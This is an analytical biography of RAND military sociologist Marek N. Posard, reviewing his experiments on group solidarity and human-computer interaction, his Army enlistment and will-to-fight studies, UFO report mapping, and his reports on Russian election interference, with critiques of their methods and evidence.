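# Marek N. Posard: the career and research of a RAND military sociologist

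## Education, career at RAND and main collaborators

Marek N. Posard is a sociologist who has worked at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation with headquarters in Santa Monica, California. He has studied why people join the US Army and why some leave early, foreign attempts to influence American elections, and the use of artificial intelligence in propaganda and security clearance checks. He briefed journalists on Russian disinformation for the National Press Foundation in September 2021, and his biography for that event gives his main interest as social problems in military organisations. Most of his RAND reports have several authors.

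RAND does research for clients, including government agencies, foundations and private firms. *Mapping Public Reports of Unidentified Aerial Phenomena Across America* (2023), by Posard, Ashley Gromis and Mary Lee, is an example of its military research. According to the report's front matter, the Office of the Secretary of Defense paid for the study. The RAND division that carried it out also operates the National Defense Research Institute, a federally funded research and development centre, meaning one that government bodies sponsor and a private organisation runs. Its sponsors include the Joint Staff, the Navy and the Marine Corps. Before release, the study's sponsor and a Pentagon office reviewed the text for security, and RAND had a George Mason University academic and a former defence official read it. Outside review is a better check on the analysis than on the choice of subject, because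 clients pay RAND to answer their own questions.

Military sociology studies armies and navies as social organisations, including who joins, how units hold together and how soldiers and civilians regard one another. In the United States, the field grew out of the surveys that Samuel Stouffer's team ran among soldiers during the Second World War. The University of Maryland later became one of its centres, largely through the sociologists David and Mady Segal. Maryland has close ties to RAND. Meredith Kleykamp, for example, is an associate professor of sociology at Maryland and a senior sociologist at RAND, according to Georgetown University's *Dr. Meredith Kleykamp*. Her research covers hiring discrimination against military spouses, the public's reception of returning veterans and ways to desegregate recruit training in the Marine Corps.

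### Training and early experiments

Posard took a B.A. and an M.A. in political science at Loyola University Chicago. According to his biography at AcademyHealth, a health research organisation, he graduated as a member of Phi Beta Kappa, the American honour society for undergraduates. He then took a Ph.D. in sociology at the University of Maryland under Jeffrey W. Lucas, who studies group processes, meaning how status, power and trust arise when people do something together. Posard's early research was in laboratory social psychology and did not involve soldiers.

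In *Status processes in human-computer interactions* (2014), Posard tested whether people apply their assumptions about gender to computers. The experiment drew on status characteristics theory, which holds that people use traits such as gender to guess how able someone is, even when the trait has no bearing on the task, unless something shows them that it is irrelevant. Participants worked on a gender-neutral task with a computer partner named James or Julie. The computers performed identically and participants rated them equally, but they thought the Julie computer was worth about 25 per cent less, according to the Institute for Gender and the Economy's *Are computers named James worth more than computers named Julie?*

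This pattern is awkward for the theory, because a name that worked as an ordinary status cue should have affected the ratings of performance, and it did not. The institute suggests that mentioning economic value may itself bring to mind assumptions about what women's work is worth. This fits the result, but a proper test would have to vary whether participants think about money before they rate the machine. Many more women than men took part, so the experiment is weak evidence about any difference between male and female users.

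In *Do people like working with computers more than human beings?* (2015), Posard and Rinderknecht moved from the gender of a machine to the more basic contrast between a machine and a person. The article appeared in *Computers in Human Behavior*, which had also published the James and Julie experiment. Rinderknecht's personal page, *R. Gordon Rinderknecht*, lists a 2020 doctorate in sociology from Maryland and a period at RAND that included research on malign foreign influence.

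Other researchers have since tested the same contrast many times. In *We and It*, Chugunova and Sele (2020) reviewed 118 experiments on people's dealings with automated partners and found that people do treat machines socially, but with less feeling. Participants in older experiments had returned favours to computers and applied gender stereotypes to them, while mostly denying that a computer deserved polite treatment. In games about sharing money, people gave less to an automated partner and felt less guilty about exploiting it. People are fairly willing to work with a machine on analytical tasks but reluctant to do so on social or moral ones. In one field experiment, chatbots sold financial services by telephone about as well as experienced staff, but purchases fell by almost 80 per cent when customers learned beforehand that the caller was a machine.

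Newer systems have not removed this reluctance. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) describes an experiment in which people lost money because they withheld trust from a partner they knew to be an AI, although the AI usually made generous choices. Participants who were unsure whether their partner was human behaved as they would with a person. There is therefore no single answer to whether people "like" working with computers, and findings from 2015 concern machines far less capable than today's.

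Posard's dissertation, *Identity Processes, Social Context, and the Formation of Social Solidarity in Groups* (2015), continued his interest in how people see a partner but no longer involved computers. He asked when group members will give up something of their own for the group, and when they will punish a partner who does not. His theory combines two older theories. Identity control theory holds that people act to keep a situation consistent with their view of who they are, and social exchange theory explains relationships by what people give each other and get back. Posard proposed that small features of the setting shape how members perceive themselves and their partners, that these perceptions change what members do, and that this behaviour leads to trust, commitment and cohesion.

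All three of his experiments used a public goods game, in which each player decides how much of a private stake to put into a common pot that grows before all players share it. Suppose there are four players and the experimenter doubles the pot before dividing it evenly. Each token contributed then returns half a token to the giver and two tokens to the group. Each player therefore does best by giving nothing, even though the group does best if everyone gives everything. Posard's participants could also spend resources to punish their partners anonymously.

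The group's structure stayed the same in all three experiments, and only the wording changed. In the first, Posard's instructions told participants that they had cooperative or competitive personality types. The second described their partners as collaborators or competitors, and the third described the group's goals as cooperative or competitive. Participants who saw themselves or their partners as cooperative gave more and spent less on punishment, and these behaviours affected the group's trust, commitment and cohesion. The wording of the goals had a much weaker effect. It changed contributions, but had no significant effect on punishment and made almost no difference to solidarity.

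Because the experiment kept the game the same and changed only a few words, there are good grounds for saying that the words caused the difference. However, participants who had just been told by the experimenter that they were cooperative may have given more because they thought the experimenter wanted them to. The weak result for group goals is some evidence against this, since mentioning a group goal also hints at what the experimenter wants, yet it had less effect. That result also counts against one part of the theory. It is interesting given Posard's later work on the military, because armed forces put great effort into telling soldiers what the common goal is.

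### Posts at RAND and its graduate school

Posard's public biographies do not include the year he joined RAND. He was working on its studies by 2015, when RAND published an evaluation of the Military Spouse Employment Partnership, a Defense Department programme that connects military spouses with employers. Gabriella Gonzalez was the first author, and Posard was one of her four co-authors. His dissertation is also dated 2015, so he started working on RAND studies before or around the time he finished his doctoral work.

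In January 2020 his title was associate military sociologist. An undated biography, PSI Network's *Marek Nathan Posard*, calls him an "associate sociologist" and adds an affiliate faculty post at the Pardee RAND Graduate School. By the September 2021 briefing he was a military sociologist and still affiliate faculty, and in 2022 he was a professor at the school. The loss of "associate" may reflect a promotion, but hosts and newspapers often shorten titles, and Army Times' *UFO sightings linked to military training locations, report finds* (2023) calls him a social scientist at RAND. His current post is unconfirmed; the last precisely dated evidence that he was at RAND is its *Policy Lab* (2024), which advertised Posard and Gromis as speakers for an online talk on 25 January 2024.

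The graduate school, now called the RAND School of Public Policy, is part of RAND. RAND describes its doctoral and M.Phil. programmes as the only ones at an independent public policy research organisation. Students learn partly by working on RAND projects through the school's On-the-Job Training programme. One Ph.D. student, Marvin Eric Polk, is an active-duty Army officer and an assistant policy researcher, according to his RAND profile. RAND's profile of Jeanne S. Ringel lists her as both director of the training programme and a senior economist, and Mark Cozad's lists him as both a professor of policy analysis and a senior political scientist. Professors there are thus often RAND researchers who also teach, and Posard's title is best understood that way. His biographies mention no courses taught or dissertations supervised.

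Some of his work did not concern the armed forces. In 2018 he received a grant from the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity, under a programme on trust and mutual respect in health care that AcademyHealth managed. His AcademyHealth biography also lists telemedicine, targeted violence in schools and new methods for detecting deception as current projects. His interest in deception later led to a study of automated lie detection.

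### The people Posard writes with

Lucas, Posard's dissertation adviser, is his link to academic sociology and has also published with him. Posard's most frequent collaborator at RAND is Todd Helmus, a behavioural scientist who works on propaganda and extremism. Helmus led *Life as a Private*, an interview study of junior soldiers, and co-wrote several of the election reports with Posard. Ben Connable, a political scientist and former Marine intelligence officer, led the *Will to Fight* project on why units and states keep fighting.

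William Marcellino, a specialist in the computer analysis of language, worked on *Will to Fight* and then on detecting foreign interference online. Christian Johnson and Hilary Reininger also joined the election research. Christopher Paul, a social scientist who studies propaganda and military information operations, wrote a 2020 essay with Posard on artificial intelligence and manipulation. The mixture of fields makes it hard to identify one person's contribution to a report, though Posard's training in experiments and group behaviour fits the questions on cohesion and persuasion particularly well.

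### Aerial phenomena and antisemitism

In an unusual project at RAND, Posard and colleagues studied where public reports of UFOs, or unidentified aerial phenomena in the government's newer term, come from. In February 2023, the US Air Force shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon that had crossed much of the country. The United States is responsible for about 5.3 million square miles of domestic airspace and cannot watch all of it, while cheap drones are adding to the number of objects in the sky. The researchers assumed that reports from the public could help officials spot threats.

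They took 101,151 reports from the website of the National UFO Reporting Center, a private body to which the Federal Aviation Administration refers people. The reports covered 1998 to 2022 and 12,783 places across the country. The team looked for statistically significant clusters of reports and then for nearby features associated with them, such as military bases, civilian airports and weather stations. The clusters were most consistently associated with military operations areas, the blocks of airspace in which the armed forces train. People within 30 kilometres of one were more likely to report a sighting. The team suspected that some of the objects were American military aircraft, and recommended that agencies tell people living near these areas about the activity overhead. They also recommended an evaluation to guide the design of a better public reporting system.

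"We don't want people reporting our own stuff," Posard told Army Times. He added that many people do not realise they live or travel under such airspace. The report appeared during a summer of excitement about the subject. Governing, a magazine for state and local officials, mentioned it alongside House hearing testimony about "non-human biologics" near crash sites.

The evidence supports the modest conclusion. The team did not try to identify any object, and the reporting centre screens only for obvious hoaxes, so the data show where people file reports, which may not be where strange things fly. People near training areas may also look up more or less often than people elsewhere. The team reran the analysis without Washington and Oregon, and with wider limits on cluster size, to see how far the pattern depended on these choices. Neither check can establish what anybody saw, but this hardly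 affects the advice to tell residents about nearby military flights, which costs little and would be sensible even if aircraft explained only a fraction of the reports.

Posard, Helmus and colleagues wrote the 24-page paper on the US strategy against antisemitism for RAND's social and economic policy division. It is part of the Expert Insights series, and RAND classes it as commentary. Co-author Luke Matthews had also worked on the 2015 evaluation of jobs for military spouses.

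## Studies of soldiers: enlistment, early departure and the will to fight

In 2016 the US Army recruited 62,000 soldiers. Its Recruiting Command wanted to know why people enlist and how Army life compares with what they expected, so it paid the RAND Arroyo Center, the part of RAND that the Army sponsors, to interview some of them. Helmus, Zimmerman and colleagues (2018) published the results as *Life as a Private*. Posard is the third of its seven authors.

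### Why soldiers join

The team interviewed 81 soldiers, most of them privates first class, at Fort Bragg, Fort Drum, Fort Riley and Fort Hood. They came from three combat fields (infantry, artillery and armour) and three support fields (medicine, maintenance and supply). At each base the researchers asked for seven soldiers from each of three fields. To stop commanders from sending only their best people, the researchers told them to choose by the last digit of a soldier's Social Security number. It is unclear how many commanders did this, but the sample suggests that some did not. The interviewees were older and higher in rank than soldiers in their first operational unit as a whole, and 40 per cent had some college education, compared with 10 per cent of that group.

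Each interview lasted about an hour, and analysts then sorted the answers into categories. They used the sociologist Charles Moskos's distinction between institutional motives, such as duty, which go beyond self-interest, and occupational motives, such as pay, which could apply to any job. Thirty-seven soldiers gave only occupational motives, 37 gave both kinds and seven gave only institutional motives.

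The most common single reason for enlisting was travel, adventure and new experiences, which 32 soldiers mentioned. Benefits such as health care and college tuition were mentioned by 25, a call to serve by 20, steady pay by 19 and a wish to get away from something at home by 17. One of those 17 said two of his childhood friends were in jail and three had died or disappeared. Half of the medics mentioned a call to serve, often because they wanted to save wounded soldiers, but nobody in maintenance or supply did.

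The soldiers gave 132 occupational reasons for enlisting and 62 institutional ones. Whether enlistment looks mainly like a job choice depends heavily on how the team classified adventure. They counted its 32 mentions as occupational, although wanting to see the world is quite different from wanting health insurance. Counting them as institutional would make the totals 100 and 94. The team's practical advice doesn't depend on this classification, because it concerns particular motives and not the two totals. They advised the Army to put more emphasis on travel, pay, benefits and friendship in the statement that guides its advertising.

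Seventy-one of the 81 soldiers had a relative who had served, and 46 of the 73 who answered a question about influences named a family member or partner. Yet only 15 said that their family's history of service had been a factor. Relatives seem to have influenced the soldiers more by encouraging them than by giving them a tradition to uphold. An earlier RAND survey found that 83 per cent of Army recruits had a close relative who had served, so the high proportion among these soldiers is probably not peculiar to this sample. But the team did not interview young people who had decided against enlisting, so the interviews cannot show how much a military family raises the chance of joining.

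### What they made of Army life

Most of the soldiers were content. Seventy of the 81 still thought that joining had been their best option, and about three-quarters would recommend the Army to someone like themselves. Their most common complaint was that they did not do the work they had trained for. Of the 78 soldiers who compared their job with their expectations, 29 said this, including 10 of the 16 medics. One medic had spent his time cleaning shipping containers and trucks. An infantryman called such chores "sweeping wet grass", but he had expected them when he enlisted.

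Only two of those 29 soldiers worked in maintenance or supply. Supply soldiers tended to have the opposite problem of expecting an easy desk job and finding the work hard. This is probably because supply clerks and mechanics have steady work in peacetime, while medics and combat soldiers train intensely for short periods and wait in between. Interviews are good for finding such differences, which a survey that only asked soldiers to rate their satisfaction would have missed.

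Recruiters contributed to some of the false expectations. Of the 51 soldiers who named a recruiter as a source of information about their job, 15 found the recruiter helpful, 13 deceptive and nine unhelpful, and the rest were neutral. One recruiter told a future tank soldier that the work was just like *Fury*, a film about a tank crew in the Second World War. Army Times' *Recruiters and NCOs pay attention* (2018) opened its coverage of the study with soldiers' wish for more honest recruiters, a complaint made by a minority of them.

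The team recommended that recruiters describe jobs more accurately. This recommendation has good support outside the interviews. Research has found that "realistic job previews", which tell applicants about the dull parts of a job as well as the attractive ones, reduce staff turnover.

Helmus and colleagues warn that their results do not generalise to the whole Army. Soldiers were recalling decisions from up to three years earlier, and their time in uniform may have changed how they explained those decisions. Small differences between groups deserve particular caution. For example, soldiers who planned an Army career gave an average of 0.93 institutional reasons, compared with 0.71 for those who planned to serve one term. The team did not test whether this difference could be due to chance and offered it as an idea for a later survey.

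A more serious problem for the findings on satisfaction is that the sample included only soldiers who had finished training and were still serving, which left out recruits who had quit, failed or left with an injury. The figure of 70 out of 81 therefore describes these soldiers fairly but is a poor guide to how recruits in general get on. Six soldiers tell their own stories in a companion volume by Zimmerman, Helmus and colleagues, with Posard as the last of four authors.

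### Why some leave early

First-term attrition, the Army's term for soldiers leaving before their first contract ends, is an old problem. Martin (1995) found that more than a quarter of first-term soldiers did not complete their enlistment, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

Researchers first looked for the cause of early departure in the recruits themselves. In *Success of First-Term Soldiers*, Buddin (2005) found that women left at higher rates than men at every stage of the first enlistment. Soldiers without a high school diploma also left at higher rates, beginning in the training for their specific job. Leaving early was related to the time a recruit spent in the Delayed Entry Program, the waiting period between signing up and starting training.

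Such traits have limited value for deciding whom to accept. The RAND researcher James Marrone studied more than two million people who joined the four Defense Department services between 2002 and 2013, and concluded that it is hard to predict at enlistment who will leave early. Military Times reported his estimates of the yearly cost of early departures, from about $200 million in the Navy to more than $400 million in the Army (*What if military recruiting could screen for wash outs*, 2020).

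Marrone then led the 2021 RAND study *Organizational and Cultural Causes of Army First-Term Attrition*, on which Posard worked. The team turned from the recruits to the Army itself, assessing whether organisational factors matter for attrition and developing hypotheses about how they might cause it. If much of the problem lies in how units treat new soldiers, the Army could lose fewer of them without turning more applicants away.

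The effect of a unit is hard to separate from the effect of the people in it. Suppose that 20 per cent of new soldiers leave one battalion early and 30 per cent leave another. The second battalion may have worse leaders, or it may have received more recruits without diplomas. Researchers can partly address this by comparing similar recruits in different units, but the units may also differ in their jobs, bases and deployments, any of which could cause soldiers to leave. Marrone's earlier result does not prove that units are to blame either, because a training injury or a family crisis is just as hard to foresee at enlistment as a bad sergeant.

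*Life as a Private* suggests some ways a unit could affect whether soldiers stay or leave. Its interviewees valued their fellow soldiers and immediate leaders most, and disliked boredom and pointless tasks. These are plausible reasons for staying or leaving, but they come from soldiers who had stayed. To find out whether the same things drive others away, researchers would need interviews with people who left, or records that link each departure to conditions in the unit.

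### Will to fight in military units

In September 2018 RAND published two reports for the Army on why people keep fighting despite danger and losses. *Will to Fight* (Connable, McNerney et al., 2018), which lists Posard sixth of ten authors, deals with military units. It defines will to fight as the disposition and decision to fight, to keep fighting and to win. Armies previously had no agreed definition of the term, and related words such as "morale", "cohesion" and "discipline" are just as loosely defined.

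The team's model of will to fight combines influences from the individual soldier, the unit, the wider military organisation, the state and society. The team rejected theories that rely on a single cause, such as the idea that soldiers fight mainly for their comrades. Cohesion, the subject of Posard's dissertation, is therefore one factor among many in the model. Analysts can apply the model to any ground combat unit and adapt it to each case.

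The researchers also built an experimental combat simulation. In test runs, adding will-to-fight factors always changed the outcome of combat, sometimes significantly. Most American military war games and simulations leave out will to fight or include only minor substitutes for it. Connable and McNerney (2018), in *The Will to Fight and the Fate of Nations*, see this as part of a dangerous mismatch, since American military theory describes war as a contest of wills.

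This is less impressive than it may seem. If the members of a simulated platoon shoot until they are dead, giving each of them some chance of freezing or running away under fire will almost certainly make the platoon do worse, because the programmer has added a new way to lose. The runs thus show that simulations are sensitive to will to fight, which is a good reason to include it, but they cannot show that the programmer chose the right chance of running away. Testing that would require comparing the simulated results with real battles, where good data on fear and morale are scarce.

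In 2018 the Army's modelling and simulation office formally recognised that its simulations represented human behaviour poorly. Hodges, Connable and colleagues later described turning RAND's model into a game and then into code for Army simulations.

### Will to fight in governments

The second report, *National Will to Fight*, by McNerney, Connable and colleagues, studies governments rather than military units. Posard is the fifth of its thirteen authors. The report defines national will to fight as a government's determination to keep up military and other operations even when success looks less likely or the necessary sacrifices grow. The definition covers economic pressure and cyberattacks as well as combat, but not the original decision to go to war. The team also left out most insurgent groups and militias.

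The researchers reviewed earlier writing, interviewed almost 70 officials and academics, and carried out 15 case studies. They paid particular attention to Korea and Russia because the Army wanted assessments of a possible war in each region. Several of the outside experts came from the University of Maryland, where Posard had trained. They included David Segal, whom the team interviewed, and Meredith Kleykamp, who reviewed the text.

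The model has 15 variables, divided into factors that influence a government's determination, contexts in which those factors operate, and mechanisms for strengthening or weakening will.

| | Political | Economic | Military |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors | Stakes, cohesion, popular support, allies, civil-military relations | Leverage | Capabilities |
| Contexts | Government type, national identity | Resilience | Conflict duration |
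| Mechanisms | Engagement, indoctrination and messaging | Pressure | Casualties |

RAND (2018) uses the Vietnam War to show why the team wanted more than military variables. The US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, judged progress largely by casualties and capabilities, and said in 1962 that every quantitative measurement showed that America was winning. In 1967 General William Westmoreland, the American commander, said that North Vietnam had reached a "crossover point" after which it could no longer sustain its losses, but the North launched the Tet Offensive the next year. Ho Chi Minh, the North's president, had said that his side could lose ten men for every one it killed and still win.

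In the model's terms, the Americans paid close attention to casualties and capabilities but too little to the stakes and the type of government. North Vietnam's leaders were fighting to unify their country and expel a foreign power, and they did not face free elections. The American government had less at stake and answered to voters, whose support fell as the war went on, so each death put more pressure on it than on North Vietnam's leaders.

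This explanation is much easier to give when one knows who won. In 1967 an analyst could have used the same 15 variables to predict an American victory, pointing to the United States' greater capabilities, its economic leverage and the North's enormous losses. Unless analysts decide in advance how much each variable counts, they can make the list fit almost any result.

Sudden changes in morale are especially difficult to model. The Dignified Rant (2018), a personal blog, gives an example from the Iran-Iraq War. By the blogger's account, Iranian morale was fatally damaged in January 1987, but this became apparent only in April 1988, and morale then recovered when Iraqi troops pushed into Iran. The blogger supports adding will to fight to simulations but asks what model could account for such swings. Iran's national identity and form of government hardly changed in those months, so a model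 would have to account for both the collapse and the quick recovery under the same conditions. The invasion raised the stakes for Iran, which may explain the recovery, but that is again an explanation after the event.

A separate criticism, published in the online national security magazine War on the Rocks, was that RAND's project looked almost exclusively at the battlefield and neglected political will. This is a fair description of the report on units, but most of the variables in the report on governments are political.

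McNerney and colleagues respond to the problem of prediction partly by calling their model exploratory and expecting users to adapt it to each conflict. They also offer hypotheses about how each variable affects will to fight that later researchers can test. The usual alternative, counting troops, tanks and bodies, had already misled American leaders in Vietnam. A list that leads analysts to consider what the enemy government stands to lose is useful even if they cannot use it to measure that loss.

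But *Structuring Cultural Analyses* (Connable, 2022) presents both models as aids to forecasting as well as description. To support this claim, analysts would need to record forecasts before a war's outcome is known and compare their accuracy with that of forecasts by people who did not use the models. They would also need to make any adjustments to the models beforehand, because otherwise defenders could blame each failed forecast on how someone had adapted them.

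## Foreign interference in US elections

Posard's next large project dealt with foreign attempts to weaken cohesion and popular support in the United States, both of which are variables in RAND's model of a government's will to fight. The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, wanted help anticipating and limiting foreign threats to elections. It paid for four RAND reports, published in 2020 and 2021, and Posard was an author of all four.

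### Reflexive control and existing divisions

The first report, *From Consensus to Conflict* (2020), reviewed research on "information efforts", the team's term for a foreign actor's organised use of messages to influence people in another country. The team traced Russia's efforts to reflexive control, a Soviet and Russian military theory.

Thomas (2019), in *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory*, describes how the method works. The sender studies how an opponent thinks, including his prejudices, likes and dislikes, then feeds him information, which can be partly true, or stages an action that makes one choice look sensible. The opponent makes that choice for his own reasons, and it serves the sender. In 1974 the Soviet writer K. V. Tarakonov described the process as giving an enemy reasons that lead him logically to a decision the other side has already picked for him.

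Thomas gives an example from 2012, when supporters of the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny received emails offering instructions for a rally against Vladimir Putin. Opening the document installed a program that overwrote their files and eventually crashed their computers. The senders, whom Thomas takes to be the Russian authorities, knew what the supporters wanted and used it to get them to damage their own computers.

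By this standard, though, a criminal who sends emails that pretend to be from a bank is also using reflexive control. Thomas counts about twenty Russian uses of the idea, in fields as different as arms negotiations, satellites and nuclear deterrence. The theory is so broad that it can describe almost any deception afterwards but is little help in predicting one.

Reflexive control also fits elections imperfectly. Russian officers wrote about manipulating particular commanders, sometimes using a psychological profile of each, and nobody can profile a whole electorate that way. *Reflexive Control and Cognitive Vulnerability in the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election* argues that Russia made up for this with an "information barrage", sending many kinds of messages to a wide audience and relying on common biases. Posard similarly described to Governing a "firehose" of falsehoods, sent out to see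 which ones people would pass on, which is closer to trial and error than to profiling an individual.

The report's main claim doesn't depend on how well the theory fits. Posard and his co-authors argued that Russia looks for and amplifies conflicts that Americans already have, which is easier than persuading people to become enemies. Such campaigns are as likely to target civil rights activists as white supremacists, and Russian ones have promoted separatism in both California and Texas. The approach has a long history, and *Beyond Propaganda* quotes Lenin's advice to use even the smallest rift between one's enemies.

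Posard told Governing that foreign meddling was nothing new, citing George Washington's warnings and European interference during the Civil War. The only change, in his view, was that the internet had made it "much cheaper to target and customize targeting of individuals". He advised officials not to rebut particular memes, because a rebuttal can spread them further, but to emphasise shared interests and publicise cases in which groups with different views had agreed.

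Paul Barrett of New York University, who had written his own report on disinformation and the 2020 election, liked this idea but doubted that it would work. He told the magazine that American society was growing more polarised, partly because of the president's own "divide-and-conquer strategy". RAND's analysis strengthens this objection, because if Russia mostly amplifies quarrels that Americans started, officials would need agreement on the very issues where it is scarce. Posard's best answer was local government, which he called a key driver of consensus. People who disagree about a president may well agree about a road, but the campaigns exploit national quarrels, and it is unclear how far local agreement would calm those.

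The report's other recommendations were to respond broadly, anticipate which groups foreign actors would target, and develop evidence-based preventive measures, according to Democracy Digest's *From Consensus to Conflict*.

### Looking for trolls on Twitter

In the second report, *Foreign Interference in the 2020 Election*, Marcellino, Johnson and colleagues tried to detect interference before the vote. They collected 2.2 million tweets about the election, posted by 630,391 accounts between 1 January and 6 May 2020. An algorithm grouped the accounts into communities according to who replied to or retweeted whom. Analysts then labelled the largest communities by what their members talked about.

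Next the team searched for trolls, which they defined as fake personas that spread extreme partisan messages. They trained a machine-learning model on tweets from about 800 known Russian trolls of 2016 and from authentic accounts. The model scored each 2020 account by how closely its language resembled the trolls'. Combining the meaning of the words with their style raised performance on the 2016 data from 80 to 97 per cent. On the 2020 data, however, this version misclassified many sincere partisans as trolls, because the team had only each account's tweets about a heated election. They switched to a version that used meaning alone.

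Many of the high-scoring accounts also followed an unusually large number of other accounts. Twitter stopped most users from following more than 5,000 others unless they had many followers themselves. The researchers defined "superconnectors" as accounts that followed more than 4,500 others and had fewer than 1.2 followers for each account they followed. Superconnectors made up about 2.5 per cent of a comparison sample of people tweeting about subjects like sport and films, but were far more common in some of the political communities.

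| Community | Accounts | Superconnectors (%) | High troll scores (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Trump | 87,712 | 21.25 | 8.10 |
| Impeachment (#russiacollusion) | 23,858 | 11.40 | 6.00 |
| Pro-Biden | 159,576 | 10.96 | 4.00 |
| Libertarian | 4,832 | 3.83 | 6.31 |
| Pro-Sanders | 91,241 | 3.90 | 2.68 |

Suspected trolls in the pro-Trump community supported the president and the QAnon conspiracy theory. Those in the pro-Biden community criticised Biden or praised his rival Bernie Sanders. Some accounts seemed to work together to push particular hashtags. After the Nevada caucuses, for example, #berniewon spread mainly through accounts that used none of the other popular hashtags, and many of these had high troll scores. The team assumed that the praise for Sanders was meant to hurt Biden, and so inferred that the effort favoured Trump.

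To check the model, the researchers read 130 of the accounts with the highest scores and judged that only two belonged to real people. But this tested only whether an account behaved like a troll, for instance by retweeting partisan material day and night and never mentioning family or hobbies. Some real people do that, and nobody established who ran the other 128 accounts. The error rate was probably higher further down the list of high-scoring accounts, which numbered about 7,100 in the pro-Trump community alone. The percentages can't be used to count trolls either. Marcellino and colleagues say that an even spread would have been 5 per cent of the accounts in every community, so the cut-off appears to have marked about a twentieth of all accounts however many were fake.

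The superconnector result has a similar weakness. The eleven largest communities were all above the 2.5 per cent baseline, but that baseline came from people who were not discussing politics. Political enthusiasts who agree to follow one another back would produce the same pattern without foreign help.

Fake accounts can also be domestic. In *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections*, Appel, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 49 networks that Meta had caught on Facebook and Instagram. Of the 13 with political or other strategic aims, five came from Russia and two from the US. Rally Forge, a US marketing firm working for the conservative group Turning Point USA, ran one of the American networks, using fake profiles that impersonated ordinary citizens. The other 36 networks were run for profit, many from the Balkans or South Asia.

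Marcellino and colleagues said that they could not attribute the activity to a specific actor, and that no single part of their analysis proved a coordinated foreign effort. RAND's press release, *Coordinated Efforts on Twitter to Interfere in the U.S. Presidential Election* (2020), called the effort "likely foreign" in its headline. A year later the National Press Foundation, summarising the researchers' briefing for journalists, wrote that they had found "the Russians" working on both sides, though the evidence had not become any stronger. The evidence supports a warning that something odd was going on in a few communities. Twitter was in a much better position to find out what it was, because it could see every tweet and login.

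### An experiment with Russian memes

The third report, *Russian Propaganda Hits its Mark* (RAND, 2020), by Helmus, Marrone, Posard and Danielle Schlang, describes one of the first randomised controlled trials to show people genuine Russian propaganda. More than 1,500 Facebook users from both sides of politics took part, according to ScienceAlert. They rated true headlines, false headlines and Russian memes, and said whether they would "like" or share each one.

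The trial tested whether revealing that Russia was the source, or showing people a short video on how to judge information online, weakened the propaganda's effect. The researchers assigned these treatments at random, so differences between the groups larger than chance would produce should be due to the treatments.

The memes provoked strong reactions along party lines, and participants who reacted very positively to one were more likely to say that they would like or share it. Across the whole sample, the treatments had only one significant effect on liking or sharing, according to the key findings reproduced by the law blog barnoldlaw (2020). People who learned the source were less likely to "like" Russian memes with a pro-American message.

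The effects were stronger in two groups that the team defined largely by their news habits. The "Partisan Left" leaned left and read the *New York Times*, while the "Partisan Right" leaned right and followed Fox News or outlets further to the right. Revealing the source made both groups less likely to "like" memes that matched their politics. The video appeared to reduce likes only among the Partisan Right, for pro-American and right-leaning memes.

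IREX, the non-profit organisation that supplied the media literacy messages, put the reduction at 8 to 17 per cent. It said the messages had this effect on partisans on both sides, which is hard to reconcile with the key findings and with ScienceAlert's statement that the video had no such effect on left-leaning users. It is also unclear whether IREX meant percentages or percentage points. If 30 per cent of a group would normally like a meme, a 17 per cent reduction leaves about 25 per cent, while a 17-point reduction leaves 13 per cent. IREX also has an interest in the result, so its figures are best read as a rough indication that the effects were modest.

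Results for subgroups need more caution than results for all participants, because a team that tests several kinds of meme, two treatments and several audiences will find some differences by chance. The finding on labels is more believable, since it appeared in both partisan groups and has an obvious explanation. Still, participants only reported what they would do, just after being told where the meme came from.

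The trial is also weak evidence that the propaganda "works". Conservatives and progressives like memes that match their politics, whoever makes them. To show that Russia was adding to American divisions, the researchers would have had to measure whether people disliked the other side more after seeing the memes.

### Do the campaigns change minds?

Other researchers have looked for such changes outside experiments. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023), Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues surveyed the same Americans repeatedly during the 2016 campaign and linked their answers to their Twitter feeds. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure to accounts from the Internet Research Agency, the Russian company that ran the trolls, and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. One per cent of users accounted for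 70 per cent of the exposure, which was concentrated among strong Republicans.

A study led by the sociologist Christopher Bail found a similar result using a month of Twitter data from late 2017. PsyPost's *Study finds no evidence Russian troll campaign impacted polarization* reports that users who mostly followed like-minded accounts were more likely to have interacted with the trolls, but that doing so had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. One would expect this if the trolls mainly reached people who already agreed with them.

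These results are a problem for the RAND series. Posard's team claimed that Russia deepens divisions, not that it converts voters, but both studies also looked for greater polarisation and did not find it. According to NSI (2021), Posard told a military audience in February 2021 that Russia's campaign had been more effective than earlier foreign ones because it used technology efficiently. The evidence that the campaign was efficient is much stronger than the evidence that it was effective.

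Appel and colleagues had Meta's own records of what people saw, which outside researchers normally lack. They found that the 49 deceptive networks of 2020 reached at least 37 million American adults on Facebook, about 15 per cent of active users there. Ordinary users spread much of the material by resharing posts, as Posard had feared. Yet among study participants who saw any of it in the 41 days before the election, it made up an average of only 0.3 per cent of the political content they viewed.

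The null results cover only posts by fake accounts. In 2016 Russian military intelligence also stole emails from Democratic officials, as the Brennan Center, a policy institute, recounts. Leaked emails can affect a campaign through ordinary news coverage, which a study of troll exposure would not measure. Surveys over a few months may also miss slow changes. Caroline Orr Bueno of the University of Maryland made this point to New Hampshire Public Radio (2024), saying that influence operations are long-term efforts that do not target one event. In the same report, Darren Linvill of Clemson University described Russia's 2024 posts as "high volume and low impact".

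In *From Panic to Policy*, Wilde (2024) concludes that foreign interference seems to succeed where people already doubt their institutions and leaders, so officials who concentrate on the propaganda may neglect the reasons for that doubt. This conclusion fits the RAND team's starting point better than it fits the team's alarm. Wilde also warns that officials may become too pessimistic about the public.

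### The government warning

Posard led the fourth report, *Countering Foreign Interference in U.S. Elections* (Posard, Reininger and Helmus, 2021), which used focus groups and interviews to study how people interpreted Russian memes. The team recruited people who liked Republicans and disliked Democrats, people with the opposite views, and people who favoured neither party. According to NSI, most did not want to describe themselves by party and preferred labels such as their profession. The team showed participants a conservative meme, a progressive meme and a public service announcement about foreign manipulation.

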